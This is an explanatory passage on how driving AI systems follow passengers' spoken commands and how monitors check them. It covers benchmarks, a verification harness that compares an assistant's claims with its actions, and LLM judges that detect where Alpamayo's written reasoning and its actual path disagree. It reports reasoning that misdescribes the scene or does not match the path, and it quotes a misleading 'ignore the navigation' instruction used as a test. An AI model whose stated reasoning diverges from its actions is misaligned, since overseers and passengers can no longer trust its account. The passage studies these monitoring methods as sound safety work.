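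A dry run can find faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only in the traffic it simulates. If the simulated car in front keeps a steady speed, a dry run of the overtaking program won't reveal the stopped-car fault. Other traffic is harder to predict than the passenger's own car. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't take passengers' commands but predicts the two separately. It uses a fixed program to calculate how the car would actually move under each candidate plan, and a learned model to predict the surrounding scene, since whether another driver gives way depends on that driver's intentions.

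Another published program, which Cui and colleagues give as an example of a failure, shows why the dry run is still useful. The passenger says that the car can start driving, and a stationary vehicle is 6.8 metres ahead. The program makes the car stop if a stationary vehicle is less than 5 metres ahead, and then proceed at the speed limit. Since 6.8 is more than 5, the car sets off towards the stationary vehicle.

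A range check would find nothing wrong because the speed is legal, and a static check would find no loops. A person might even find the distance test reassuring. A dry run of a few seconds would show whether the car collides or the control function brakes in time. It might also expose a second fault. The instruction to proceed comes after the instruction to stop, with no alternative branch. Unless `stop` keeps control until the road is clear, the car would pause for one step and then drive on, even if the other vehicle were only 4 metres away.

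Cui and colleagues attribute failures like this to slow planning, because a language model can't reconsider the scene at every moment. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the obstacle was stationary and in the scene description from the start. A loop that rechecked the distance at every step, like the one in the overtaking program, would not have needed another answer from the language model.

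Of the four, only the human reader can judge whether the passenger wants to end up in the right lane. But the passenger, who knows the answer, is sitting in a moving car and probably doesn't read Python, and an engineer who could read the code wasn't there when the passenger spoke.

### What the benchmark measured

Ma and colleagues tested these programs on LaMPilot-Bench, which has 4,900 scenes, and set aside 500 of them for testing. Each scene has an instruction, a starting position and a condition for success. A lane change, for example, succeeds when the car is in the intended lane and roughly parallel to it. Almost half of the scenes concern speed or following distance, 1,500 concern the route through a junction, and 400 involve overtaking. The instructions average 7.6 words.

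A task fails if it takes longer than 60 seconds or ends in a collision. Successful runs also receive a driving score, weighted 50% for staying clear of other vehicles, 30% for keeping a steady speed and 20% for finishing quickly. Each percentage point in the collision rate subtracts five points.

The results date from late 2023 and say little about what current models can do. The last column below comes from subtraction:

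| Driver | Tasks completed | Collisions | Failed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 72.4% | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4, three example programs | 84.7% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4, after human feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Human with a keyboard | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Most of GPT-4's failures were therefore not crashes. Some must have been misread commands, but others could have been correct programs that ran out of time, or programs with a bug in an otherwise correct plan. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. A misread command can also be counted as a collision, or even as a completed task if the car happened to end up in the required state.

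The benchmark also left out the commands most likely to be misread. Cui and colleagues explain that senior evaluators checked each instruction and sent it back for rewriting if it was ambiguous or didn't correspond to exactly one goal. That is sensible for grading programs automatically, but real passengers' commands aren't checked and rewritten first, so the completion rates are probably higher than they would be with real passengers.

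The collision rates of 4.1% and 0.9% also can't come from 500 test scenes, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.2. The published percentages fit 98 scenes for the runs without feedback and 110 for the runs with it. If those counts are right, GPT-4 had four collisions without examples, one with examples and one after feedback. Three fewer collisions is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a safety claim.

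The feedback procedure is a form of inspection that happens before any passenger is waiting. A person watched the result of each program in the simulator, judged whether it did what the instruction intended, and commented in ordinary language. The model used the comments to revise the program. Each model had 100 practice scenes. Once the person was satisfied, the program went into a library, and the system could retrieve it for similar instructions. The remaining risk is that the system retrieves an approved program for the wrong command, since "turn left" and "turn right" are very similar sentences.

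Feedback didn't help every model. Llama 2 completed 63.3% of tasks with three examples but only 32.7% in the feedback setting, and PaLM 2's rate fell from 71.4% to 45.5%. A library of approved programs seems useful only to a model that can adapt them.

Cui and colleagues found a larger effect in CARLA, which has more realistic traffic. There they used navigation instructions instead of coordinates. Without examples, the language model covered 48.7% of the route distance but broke so many rules or hit so many things that its driving score was 0. Three examples raised the score to 17.3, and 50 pieces of code learned from human feedback raised it to 65.4. Two expert driving systems scored 63.4 and 68.1. As in LaMPilot-Bench, the model received exact information about the scene, so these scores don't reflect perception errors.

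### A safe function can still carry out the wrong manoeuvre

Ma and colleagues describe two layers of protection. The language model accounts for safety when it writes the program, and the driving functions contain hard safety constraints. They call these constraints a fail-safe that works regardless of the model's output.

Their own results count against this, because GPT-4's programs called those functions and still collided in some runs. The functions may have prevented some collisions, but a fail-safe that worked regardless of the model's output would have prevented the rest too. In their later review, Cui and colleagues conclude that a language model should not directly control safety-critical functions. They give this as a main reason for letting the model change only settings in real-car designs such as Talk2Drive.

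Even if every function worked perfectly, the car could still do the wrong thing. Suppose a passenger asks for the left lane and the model writes `get_right_lane` by mistake. If the right lane is empty, `is_safe_enter` returns true and the car moves into it. `set_target_lane` receives the lane and can check the traffic, but it doesn't receive the passenger's sentence, so it can't verify that the lane is the one the passenger asked for.

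The engineer could use separate software to extract "left" from the transcript, and a static check could then require the program to call `get_left_lane` and not `get_right_lane`. This would check one narrow part of the passenger's intent, and it is possible only because the function names have fixed meanings. It would not catch a command that the speech recogniser had misheard. It would also raise false alarms over programs that correctly use both lanes, such as one that overtakes and then returns the car to its original lane.

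### Newer models, with one command at a time

For models from 2026, the nearest comparison is *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), in which four models drove a real Toyota Corolla by calling driving functions directly instead of writing whole programs. The course was 127 metres long and marked with cones in a car park, and the speed limit was 3.5 metres per second. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its best attempt, and neither Grok 4.6 nor GPT-5.6 Sol got past the first corner. Common failures included misjudging which side of a line of cones the lane was on and acting on out-of-date images. The task was the same throughout, so the test doesn't measure how well the models understand passengers.

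Each call to its function for moving the car contains a direction, a steering percentage, a target speed, a duration and a written reason. The duration must be between 5 and 60 seconds, and the car brakes when it runs out. This limits how long a mistaken command can last, a safeguard the overtaking program lacks. Braking is a good default in an empty car park, but on a motorway the program would have to hand over to an autopilot instead.

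Ramabadran and colleagues first built an interface that rejected any path the car couldn't follow. Each rejection used up a full turn while the car kept moving or stood still, and the models' next guesses were often rejected too. So the final version reduces most excessive values to the nearest permitted value and rejects only speeds above a ceiling. This gets the car moving, but the drawback for a passenger's command is that if the model requests something the car can't do, the car does something else, and someone has to notice the difference. DrivingBench helps by reporting the measured steering on the same scale as the request.

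The written reason is recorded but has no effect on the car. Ramabadran and colleagues found that it made failures much easier to explain afterwards. A monitor could also read it before the car moved, but would see the model's account of the command, not the command itself.

Separate calls are easier to check than a program because each one contains actual numbers, but they show only what the car will do in the next few seconds. If the model omits the step that brings the car back after overtaking a lorry, an inspector can see this in a program before the overtaking starts, but with separate calls only when the car has passed the lorry and the next call doesn't arrive.

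### Checking calls against written rules before they run

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) presents the most developed example of automatic inspection, a verification harness, which is software that checks each action a language model proposes before the action runs. The paper's in-cabin assistant handles functions such as windows, climate, lighting, navigation and charging. It doesn't plan the car's motion, so the results can't show that the same method would work for driving.

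The harness uses rules that a language model translates once from the manufacturer's written policy. Ordinary code can then apply some of these rules without the model. For example, the policy requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the two rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the harness works out the state of the car after that action, finds two windows above the limit, and returns the missing commands for the assistant to add. The assistant revises its proposal, and the harness checks it again.

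This is a small dry run, and it works well because the effect of closing a window is easy to predict. The effect of a lane change is harder to predict because it depends on what other drivers do.

Another 25 checks in ordinary code supplement these rules. One rejects values that a function doesn't accept, such as a window called "FRONT". Another blocks any identifier that no earlier function returned, so the assistant can't navigate to an invented location. A third compares what the assistant claims to have done with what it actually did. Some would carry over quite directly to driving programs. For instance, a rule could require every call to `set_target_lane` to follow a successful call to `is_safe_enter`.

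The harness also keeps a list of the driver's explicit requests and uses it to check any claim that the job is finished. For "overtake the lorry, then come back into this lane", the list would have two entries, and a program with only one lane change would not satisfy both. The list's accuracy depends on the software that extracts it from the driver's words.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the harness in a competition on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model. The hidden test had 30 tasks, and the assistant tried each one three times:

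| Measure | With the harness | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single try | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks with at least one success in three tries | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks with three successes in three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Average time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The third row matters most because a driver needs the assistant to work every time, and the difference in that row is a single task. The checks always gave the same result for the same proposal, but the model wrote a different proposal on each try. The harness had no check to apply when no rule covered the task. It also used more than four times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 270 metres in 19.2 seconds.

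The assistant succeeded in 90% of single tries on tasks where it had to admit that something wasn't available, but in only 50% on ambiguous requests. With only ten tasks of each type, the exact numbers don't mean much, but Bouchekir and colleagues' explanation for the difference is convincing. Code can check whether a location exists and whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but it can't judge whether the request was unclear enough to require a question. The harness leaves that decision to a second language model, which sometimes gets it wrong.

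## Direct trajectories: how a command bends a path and what a monitor sees

If a language model writes a program, a checker can search it for `get_left_lane`. A vision-language-action model may output only positions, and a path into the wrong street can be as smooth and legal as a path into the right one. Tests from 2026 show that such models often drive well without following the instruction.

### From words to waypoints

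*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presented an early model of this kind, which drives a simulated car from start to finish. It takes in images from four cameras, distance measurements from a laser scanner and an instruction such as "Turn left at the next T-junction". A vision network condenses the camera and laser data from each moment into 406 tokens, and a second component reduces those to four. A language model with 7 billion parameters then processes the tokenized instruction and the recent history of the scene as a single sequence.

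A small output network turns the result into waypoints and a yes-or-no flag for whether the car has completed the instruction. Two conventional controllers then compute the steering, throttle and brake values needed to follow the waypoints. The model doesn't write out the word "left" at any stage, so the word can affect the path only by changing numbers throughout the network.

The training data came from a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data. Shao and colleagues cut its drives into about 64,000 clips of 2 to 20 seconds and labelled each one with an instruction matching what the driver had done. Training penalises the distance between the model's waypoints and the driver's, along with errors in the flag. This rewards the right path even when the model ignores the instruction. For example, if the car is already slowing down in a left-turn lane, the model can predict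 a left turn from the images alone.

The flag is the only output about the instruction. Shao and colleagues trained the model to reject misleading instructions, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, by marking them as completed after about a second. A "yes" can therefore mean either that the car has carried out the instruction or that the model has rejected it.

*BEVDriver* (Winter, Azer and Flohr, 2025) follows the same general design but first combines the camera and laser data into a map of features seen from above. Its language model also predicts waypoints directly, without a separate planner to choose the manoeuvre.

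### Vega: a newer design with about 100,000 instructed scenes

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vega* that waypoints alone, which are only a few numbers, provide too little training signal for a network that must interpret images and free-form language. Their model therefore learns to predict a future camera image as well as the path. It receives four front-camera images and an instruction, and outputs eight movements, each with a forward distance, a sideways distance and a change of heading.

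Vega produces both the path and the predicted image by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Training penalises errors in estimating the noise, weighting the path and the image equally. In one comparison, removing the image prediction cut the score on the NAVSIM v2 driving benchmark from 76.0 to 48.9.

The researchers also leave out the text at random during training, so the model learns to predict with and without it. When driving, the model can then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, so that the instruction bends the path more. In *doPlan*, Roy, Tandon and colleagues increased a similar setting in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2.0, and the path changed more, but not reliably in the requested direction.

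Vega's instructions came from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which labelled 85,109 training scenes and 12,144 test scenes. It looked at 14 frames from each scene, ten of them from after the moment when Vega has to choose a path, then described what the car went on to do and turned this into an instruction. Simple rules based on speed and turning supplemented it, because such models are poor at judging a car's own motion from video. The instructions can give away part of the answer because they describe what the human driver actually did, whereas a real passenger speaks before anybody knows how the manoeuvre will go.

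The full Vega model scored 86.9 out of 100 on NAVSIM v2, and 89.4 with a best-of-six strategy. Zuo and colleagues take these results as a sign of robust instruction following, which NAVSIM doesn't measure. The direct evidence of instruction following is a set of example pictures in which Vega speeds up, slows down or holds its speed as told. These examples show that the instruction can change the path correctly, but not how often it does.

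### Same road, different words

Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, measured how much the wording matters. They ran LMDrive and BEVDriver on simulated routes and kept the weather, traffic and random seed the same while they changed the instructions. Each route had eight versions of its instructions in each of four families. For "Proceed ahead and make a left turn", the families look like this:

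| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words and word order | "Just up ahead, take a left." |
| Vague | Direction, distance or timing is missing | "Make a turn up ahead." |
| Noise | Capitals, punctuation or typing errors | "turm left at the junciton." |
| Misleading | The instruction contradicts the route | "Ignore the navigation and turn right." |

The evaluation used the CARLA simulator's standard scores. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic violation, so higher is better. The driving score is the product of the two. If the car strays too far from the route, the simulator ends the run.

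On the short routes, which are under 150 metres, the averages were:

| Wording | LMDrive: driving score | LMDrive: completion | LMDrive: infraction score | BEVDriver: driving score | BEVDriver: completion | BEVDriver: infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 74.92 | 0.935 | 70.20 | 81.30 | 0.874 |
| Paraphrase | 55.46 | 59.58 | 0.934 | 61.22 | 69.35 | 0.886 |
| Vague | 55.22 | 57.66 | 0.935 | 60.44 | 62.03 | 0.973 |
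| Noise | 56.03 | 62.66 | 0.895 | 69.67 | 76.18 | 0.916 |
| Misleading | 36.76 | 45.50 | 0.855 | 37.70 | 43.32 | 0.861 |

Paraphrasing the instructions lowered LMDrive's driving score by about 15 points but barely changed its infraction score. The car failed to go where it was told but did not commit more infractions, so a monitor of collisions and traffic rules would have detected little difference.

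The vague instructions are a slightly unfair test. Hamid and colleagues count them as preserving the goal, but "Make a turn up ahead" leaves out the direction, so a sensible driver at a crossroads would ask. A model that can output only waypoints has to pick a direction, and the waypoints don't show that it guessed.

A low score under misleading wording is also hard to interpret. The car may have lost its way, or it may have obeyed the override and turned right, which is usually correct when a real passenger says "turn right instead".

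### Does the car offend less because it drives less?

The infraction score isn't adjusted for distance, and a car whose run ends early has fewer chances to hit anything. With the original wording, LMDrive lost 0.065 points over 75% of the route. With paraphrases it lost 0.066 over 60%, roughly 28% more per metre. The car therefore drove a little worse for the distance it covered, but the effect is tiny. At the original rate per metre, the score with paraphrases would have been about 0.948 instead of 0.934. In Shao and colleagues' own repeated runs on the short routes, the infraction score of their best version varied by about 0.02.

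The routes longer than 500 metres are a tougher test of the argument, because rewording sometimes helped:

| Wording | LMDrive: driving score | LMDrive: completion | LMDrive: infraction score | BEVDriver: driving score | BEVDriver: completion | BEVDriver: infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.63 | 44.25 | 0.821 | 48.90 | 59.70 | 0.820 |
| Paraphrase | 40.75 | 47.77 | 0.831 | 43.31 | 45.23 | 0.957 |
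| Vague | 28.54 | 33.83 | 0.807 | 31.25 | 31.97 | 0.949 |
| Noise | 45.07 | 59.76 | 0.807 | 42.78 | 45.74 | 0.937 |
| Misleading | 31.24 | 40.04 | 0.806 | 34.65 | 40.23 | 0.897 |

LMDrive's driving score rose by 5.11 points with paraphrases and by 9.44 with typing errors. Chance seems unlikely to explain the larger gain, since Shao and colleagues' repeated runs on routes of this length varied by about 2.3 points, but Hamid and colleagues don't report a spread for their own runs. When Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the variants instead of using templates, paraphrases raised the score again, by 7.98, but noise lowered it by 5.04. They suspect that a new wording occasionally happens to work better on hard routes, where the model often fails anyway. These results suggest that rewording a command doesn't always make the car drive worse.

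LMDrive covered 33.83% of the route with vaguely worded commands and 59.76% with commands containing typing errors, but its infraction score was 0.807 in both cases, so a monitor that tracked only that score would have missed the difference.

For BEVDriver, the infraction score was misleading. Vague wording nearly halved the distance the car covered but raised its infraction score from 0.820 to 0.949, which on its own would suggest that vague instructions make the car safer. Hamid and colleagues explain that the car leaves the route early and so stops incurring penalties. They recommend judging robustness by route completion instead.

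Runs with vague wording mostly ended with the car leaving the route, whereas runs with noise more often ended with it stuck or hesitating until time ran out. Hamid and colleagues call the first kind a silent failure, because the car chooses a plausible but wrong manoeuvre and shows no sign of confusion. A passenger can respond to a car that hesitates, but has no such warning before a wrong turn. With GPT-4o's vague instructions, LMDrive lost 33.77 points on the short routes, more than with GPT-4o's misleading instructions.

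The simulator detects a wrong turn by comparing the car's path with the intended route, which it has stored. A real car could make the same comparison when the instruction only repeats a route that is already in the navigation system. If the passenger says "actually, turn left here", the old route is out of date, and the car can get a new one only by interpreting the command.

### When the instruction is reversed

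The two models in that experiment are fairly old, and neither always finished its route even with the original wording. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with a stricter method. The researchers start the car twice in the same scene with conflicting instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, and require it to carry out both. A car that always turns left would complete half of the individual instructions but none of the pairs.

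The test used 64 pairs of opposite instructions in the CARLA simulator, with three phrasings of each pair. LMDrive completed 12.24% of the single instructions but no pairs. Across the six main models, 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction. No model completed both halves of any pair in all three phrasings.

The objection about distance doesn't apply to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, because it didn't avoid trouble by stopping early. In 30 pairs set in reconstructions of real streets, it scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the reference path. It never collided or left the road, but it completed only 11.67% of the single instructions and no pairs.

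Not all of these failures are misread commands, because the criteria are strict. For example, the car has to hold a requested speed through an entire marked stretch. When the researchers applied looser criteria in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 completed 30.73% of the pairs instead of 1.04%, so it often did something close to the request without finishing it properly. But in the reconstructed streets, it completed no pairs even under the looser criteria.

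A separate measurement on recorded drives suggests that instructions can have little effect on the path. In 441 scenes, two human-rated reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average. Changing the instruction moved four models' paths by an average of only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, depending on the model.

### Passenger-style instructions on real recordings

*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* used recordings of real streets and the doScenes dataset. Its instructions resemble passengers' requests, but six annotators wrote them from the recordings, putting down what they would have told a taxi driver to get the same motion.

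The researchers inserted these instructions into the prompt of OpenEMMA, an open-source system that uses a general vision-language model to describe the scene, list important road users and state the car's intent. It then outputs ten pairs of speed and curvature, and ordinary code adds these up into a path. The prompt told the model to put the passenger's instruction first unless it was unsafe. The researchers ran 849 scenes with and without instructions and measured the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path, in metres. Many scenes had several instructions, so the table gives the best, average and worst results for each scene, averaged over all scenes:

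| Scenes | No instruction | Best instruction | Average instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,201.443 | 9.999 | 78.527 | 151.420 |
| Without the most extreme errors | 2.879 | 2.732 | 2.929 | 3.11 |

The researchers report a 98.7% reduction in error from the first number in the top row to the third. But an average error of over six kilometres means something has gone badly wrong. Only about twenty scenes produced the extreme errors, so their predicted paths must have been off by roughly 260 kilometres each. In many of these scenes the car should have stood still, and the instruction often helped the model keep it there. That is a real benefit, but one line of code limiting how far a car can travel in a few seconds would have caught the same errors.

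Without those scenes, the average instruction made the path slightly worse than no instruction. The reported 5.1% improvement applies only to the best instruction for each scene, which the researchers could identify only after measuring the errors. OpenEMMA's output also varies from run to run, so picking the best of several runs would lower the error even if the instructions had no effect.

The error depended partly on how the instruction was phrased. Instructions of nine to twelve words lowered it from 2.916 to 2.887 metres, and those that mentioned a moving object, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.830 to 2.764. Instructions of up to four words raised it from 3.001 to 3.323, and those that mentioned nothing in the scene raised it from 3.014 to 3.397. This is a problem for a passenger interface, because people in a hurry tend to say things like "turn left", which is short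 and mentions nothing in the scene.

In individual scenes the effect could be large. One predicted path turned left into oncoming traffic without an instruction, but went straight when the model was told "Go straight when the stoplight turns green". Such an improvement shows that the path came closer to the one the human driver chose, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't prove that the model understood the instruction. *Vision and Language*, from the same group, adds that a planner that gives too much weight to words like "stop" or "wait" may brake needlessly or freeze at a junction.

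Two of the researchers, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), later recorded 135 instructions that one passenger actually spoke on 28 drives in one city, in *Instructions Before Actions*. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" for 43.7% of the manoeuvres that the researchers could match with Google Maps directions, and never gave a distance. Four driving models then predicted the next three seconds of motion with and without the instruction. Before any extra training, the instruction changed each model's average error by less than five centimetres. Alpamayo 2 Super predicted about nine in ten turns correctly, but its error was almost the same without the instruction, so it probably inferred most of the turns from the scene and the car's recent motion.

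Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also froze recordings at real junctions and asked for legal manoeuvres that the driver had not made. Alpamayo 2 Super followed 32% of these requests from 15 metres before the stop line, 10% from 5 metres and 2% at the line. That decline would be a serious problem for a passenger who notices a mistake late and calls out "no, left!" But another model, Qwen-Drive, followed 93% of the requests at the line. The recordings also can't show whether a car would have corrected its path a moment later.

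### What a monitor can calculate

A monitor can still learn a lot from waypoints, especially if it has other data to combine them with:

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What else the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking | Distance between successive waypoints, divided by the time between them | The speed limit, to judge whether the speed is legal |
| Curvature | Change in heading, divided by the distance travelled | The car's steering limits and the grip of the road |
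| Clearance | Gap between the car's outline and other objects at each waypoint | The size, position and likely movement of those objects |
| Lane and road edge | Position of each waypoint on the road | A map or detected lane markings |

In the first section's example of a car slowing down from 50 km/h, the waypoints were 6.8, 13.3, 19.5 and 25.4 metres ahead, half a second apart. The distances between them give speeds of about 49, 47, 45 and 42 km/h. The car is braking gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, on a straight path.

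These numbers describe the motion precisely, but they don't show which command, if any, the car is following. The passenger may have said "slow down a little", and the model may have understood that correctly or misread it as "stop at the next corner". The first two seconds could look identical either way. The car may also be slowing for a pedestrian and ignoring the passenger.

The opposite problem arises at a T-junction. Here are two paths at about 18 km/h, with positive numbers to the left:

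```
left:   (2.5,  0.2) (4.9,  0.9) (7.1,  2.1) (9.0,  3.7)
right:  (2.5, -0.2) (4.9, -0.9) (7.1, -2.1) (9.0, -3.7)
```

Both paths have the same speed and turning radius, about 12 metres. If both roads are open and clear, both paths pass every check in the table. The minus signs show which way the car will go, but not which way the passenger asked to go.

A simple check can usually get the passenger's intent from the transcript. In their experiments, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer classed a path as a left or right turn if its final heading differed by more than 30 degrees from straight ahead. A car could run the same test in a few lines of code and compare the result with the passenger's "left" or "right". Some models also output written reasoning or a manoeuvre label, which the monitor can also compare with the path. Commands like "pull in behind the white van" are harder to check because the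 monitor also has to find the van. *Language2Drive* can score requests for a particular parking space only because its researchers defined the boundaries of each space in advance.

Even a simple left-or-right test only works once the turn appears in the predicted path. In Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's recordings, the passenger typically gave the first instruction 22.8 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete, but the models they tested predict only 3 to 6.4 seconds ahead. For much of the time before the turn, a model's waypoints lead straight on whether or not it processed the command correctly. Roy and colleagues found the same problem in a larger set of recordings. Of the turns they matched to 612 instructions, most began after the predicted path had ended. Only 4.4% came early enough to test, and in those cases the instruction increased movement towards the requested side by just 1.3 percentage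 points.

With a three-second path, a wrong turn first appears about three seconds before the car begins it. A program can react in that time, but a passenger would have to be watching the screen. A longer path would show the turn sooner, but its far end depends on guesses about traffic the car hasn't met yet.

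## Checking a trajectory against the model's own written reasoning

Some driving models write a sentence of reasoning before each path, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." This seems to avoid the problem with waypoints, because a person or a program can read which manoeuvre the model has chosen and why. If a passenger has asked for the left lane and the sentence describes moving right, the mistake is visible before the car changes lanes.

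The model's written reasoning is useful for checking a trajectory only if it describes the scene correctly and the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre it states. Reasoning that cites a red light doesn't justify slowing down if the light is green. If the trajectory doesn't match the stated manoeuvre, a reader would be inspecting one plan while the car followed another.

### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

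Most of the evidence comes from Alpamayo, the family of NVIDIA models from the tests above. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. The model takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a user's command. It first writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its cause. A second network then uses diffusion, as Vega does, to produce a series of accelerations and curvatures, which ordinary code converts into about six seconds of waypoints.

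According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the second network uses both the sentence and the data that the first network has stored about the images, the prompt and the recent motion. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the path can also follow directly from the images, so the design doesn't guarantee that the sentence and the path agree. During training, NVIDIA rewards the model when they match, and it reports that this improved consistency by 37%.

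### About half of the pairs pass both tests

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested both conditions on Alpamayo 1.5. They ran it in a simulator that rebuilds real drives as 3D scenes, and collected 150 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a path. They chose the pairs to cover many kinds of road and manoeuvre, so unusual situations are more common in the set than on a normal drive.

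Annotators judged each sentence from the camera video, without looking at the path. To count as reliable, a sentence had to describe the scene correctly, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported it. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane" failed because the vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 150 sentences, 50 (33.3%) were unreliable, and 43 of those described the scene incorrectly or included claims that the images could not support.

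The annotators also judged whether each path carried out its sentence. For 26 of the 100 reliable sentences, the path did not. So 74 of the 150 pairs, or 49%, passed both tests.

Only 17 of the 150 paths were unsafe, so many of the failures were wrong explanations of acceptable driving. The labels mostly reflect one person's judgement. A second annotator independently labelled just ten of the pairs, and agreed with the first on nine of the reliability labels and all ten of the consistency labels.

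Reliability depended heavily on what the sentence was about:

| Decision or reason in the sentence | Reliable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Keeping a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| The intended route | 11 of 25 | 44% |
| Changing lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A sentence can appear in more than one row. The strong rows cover things a car does without being asked, while the weak ones are much closer to what passengers ask for. The result for routes may understate the model's ability, because the researchers gave it the same text prompt in every scene and it may have had to guess where the car was supposed to go.

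### Three monitors and a road that bends

People can't label every path while a car is driving, so Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors to compare the path with the sentence. They tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable sentences.

The simplest monitor compares action labels. It searches the model's written reasoning for about 200 known phrases and turns them into actions such as "steer left". It then derives actions from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature, and raises an alarm if any action from the reasoning is missing or out of order. This works only if the reasoning uses phrases on the list.

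The next monitor gives the sentence and the raw waypoints to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. A judge can cope with unfamiliar wording, but raw waypoints measure sideways movement relative to the car's initial heading, so a car that stays in its lane on a bend still shows a large sideways movement.

The third monitor adds the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map. In one scene, the model's written reasoning described nudging left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. A judge given only the raw waypoints flagged a mismatch. But the road bent right, and relative to the lane the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Given these lane positions, the same judge accepted the path.

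To compare the monitors, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real mismatches that the monitor catches):

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)`

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, and 21 were correct (84% precision). It caught 21 of the 26 real mismatches (81% recall), which gives an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every pair would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.41.

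| Judge | Raw waypoints: caught (of 26) | Raw waypoints: false alarms (of 74) | Raw waypoints: F1 | With lane data: caught (of 26) | With lane data: false alarms (of 74) | With lane data: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

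Label matching scored 0.38, slightly worse than flagging everything. The lane data helped all four judges, mainly by removing false alarms. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run locally, did better with lane data than Opus 5.5 did without it. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, because the scoring guide and examples also changed to fit the new data.

Even with lane data, the monitor has no measurements of other vehicles, so it can only infer from the car's own speed whether a path keeps its distance from the car in front. It also compares the path with whichever lane fits it best, so a path that takes the wrong branch at a fork may look like ordinary lane keeping. The judge can still detect the wrong turn from the change in heading and the raw waypoints, which it also receives, but not from the distance to the lane centre.

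Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second, but DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one with lane data. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second.

### Mismatched paths were more often dangerous

Where the written sentence was reliable, seven of the 26 paths inconsistent with it were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 consistent paths (3%). One of the unsafe paths turned left into the kerb. These percentages are imprecise because only nine paths were unsafe, but the pattern was similar in a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, ten of which were inconsistent.

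The lane-aware monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths with every judge. It also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones, so an alarm is poor evidence of danger. Two simple safety monitors that did not use the sentence caught no more than four of the nine, though Yu and colleagues point out that better ones exist.

Some of those alarms on safe paths are useful for catching misread commands. If a car announces a lane change but stays safely in its lane, it passes a safety check without doing what it announced. The annotators found 19 paths that were safe but inconsistent with the model's written reasoning. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 14 of them, and four of its 18 alarms on safe paths wrongly reported a mismatch.

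### Does the sentence influence the path?

A monitor can detect a mismatch between the written reasoning and the trajectory even if the reasoning has no effect on the trajectory. Whether it has an effect matters when someone wants to use the reasoning as advance notice of what the car will do, or to correct the car by editing the reasoning.

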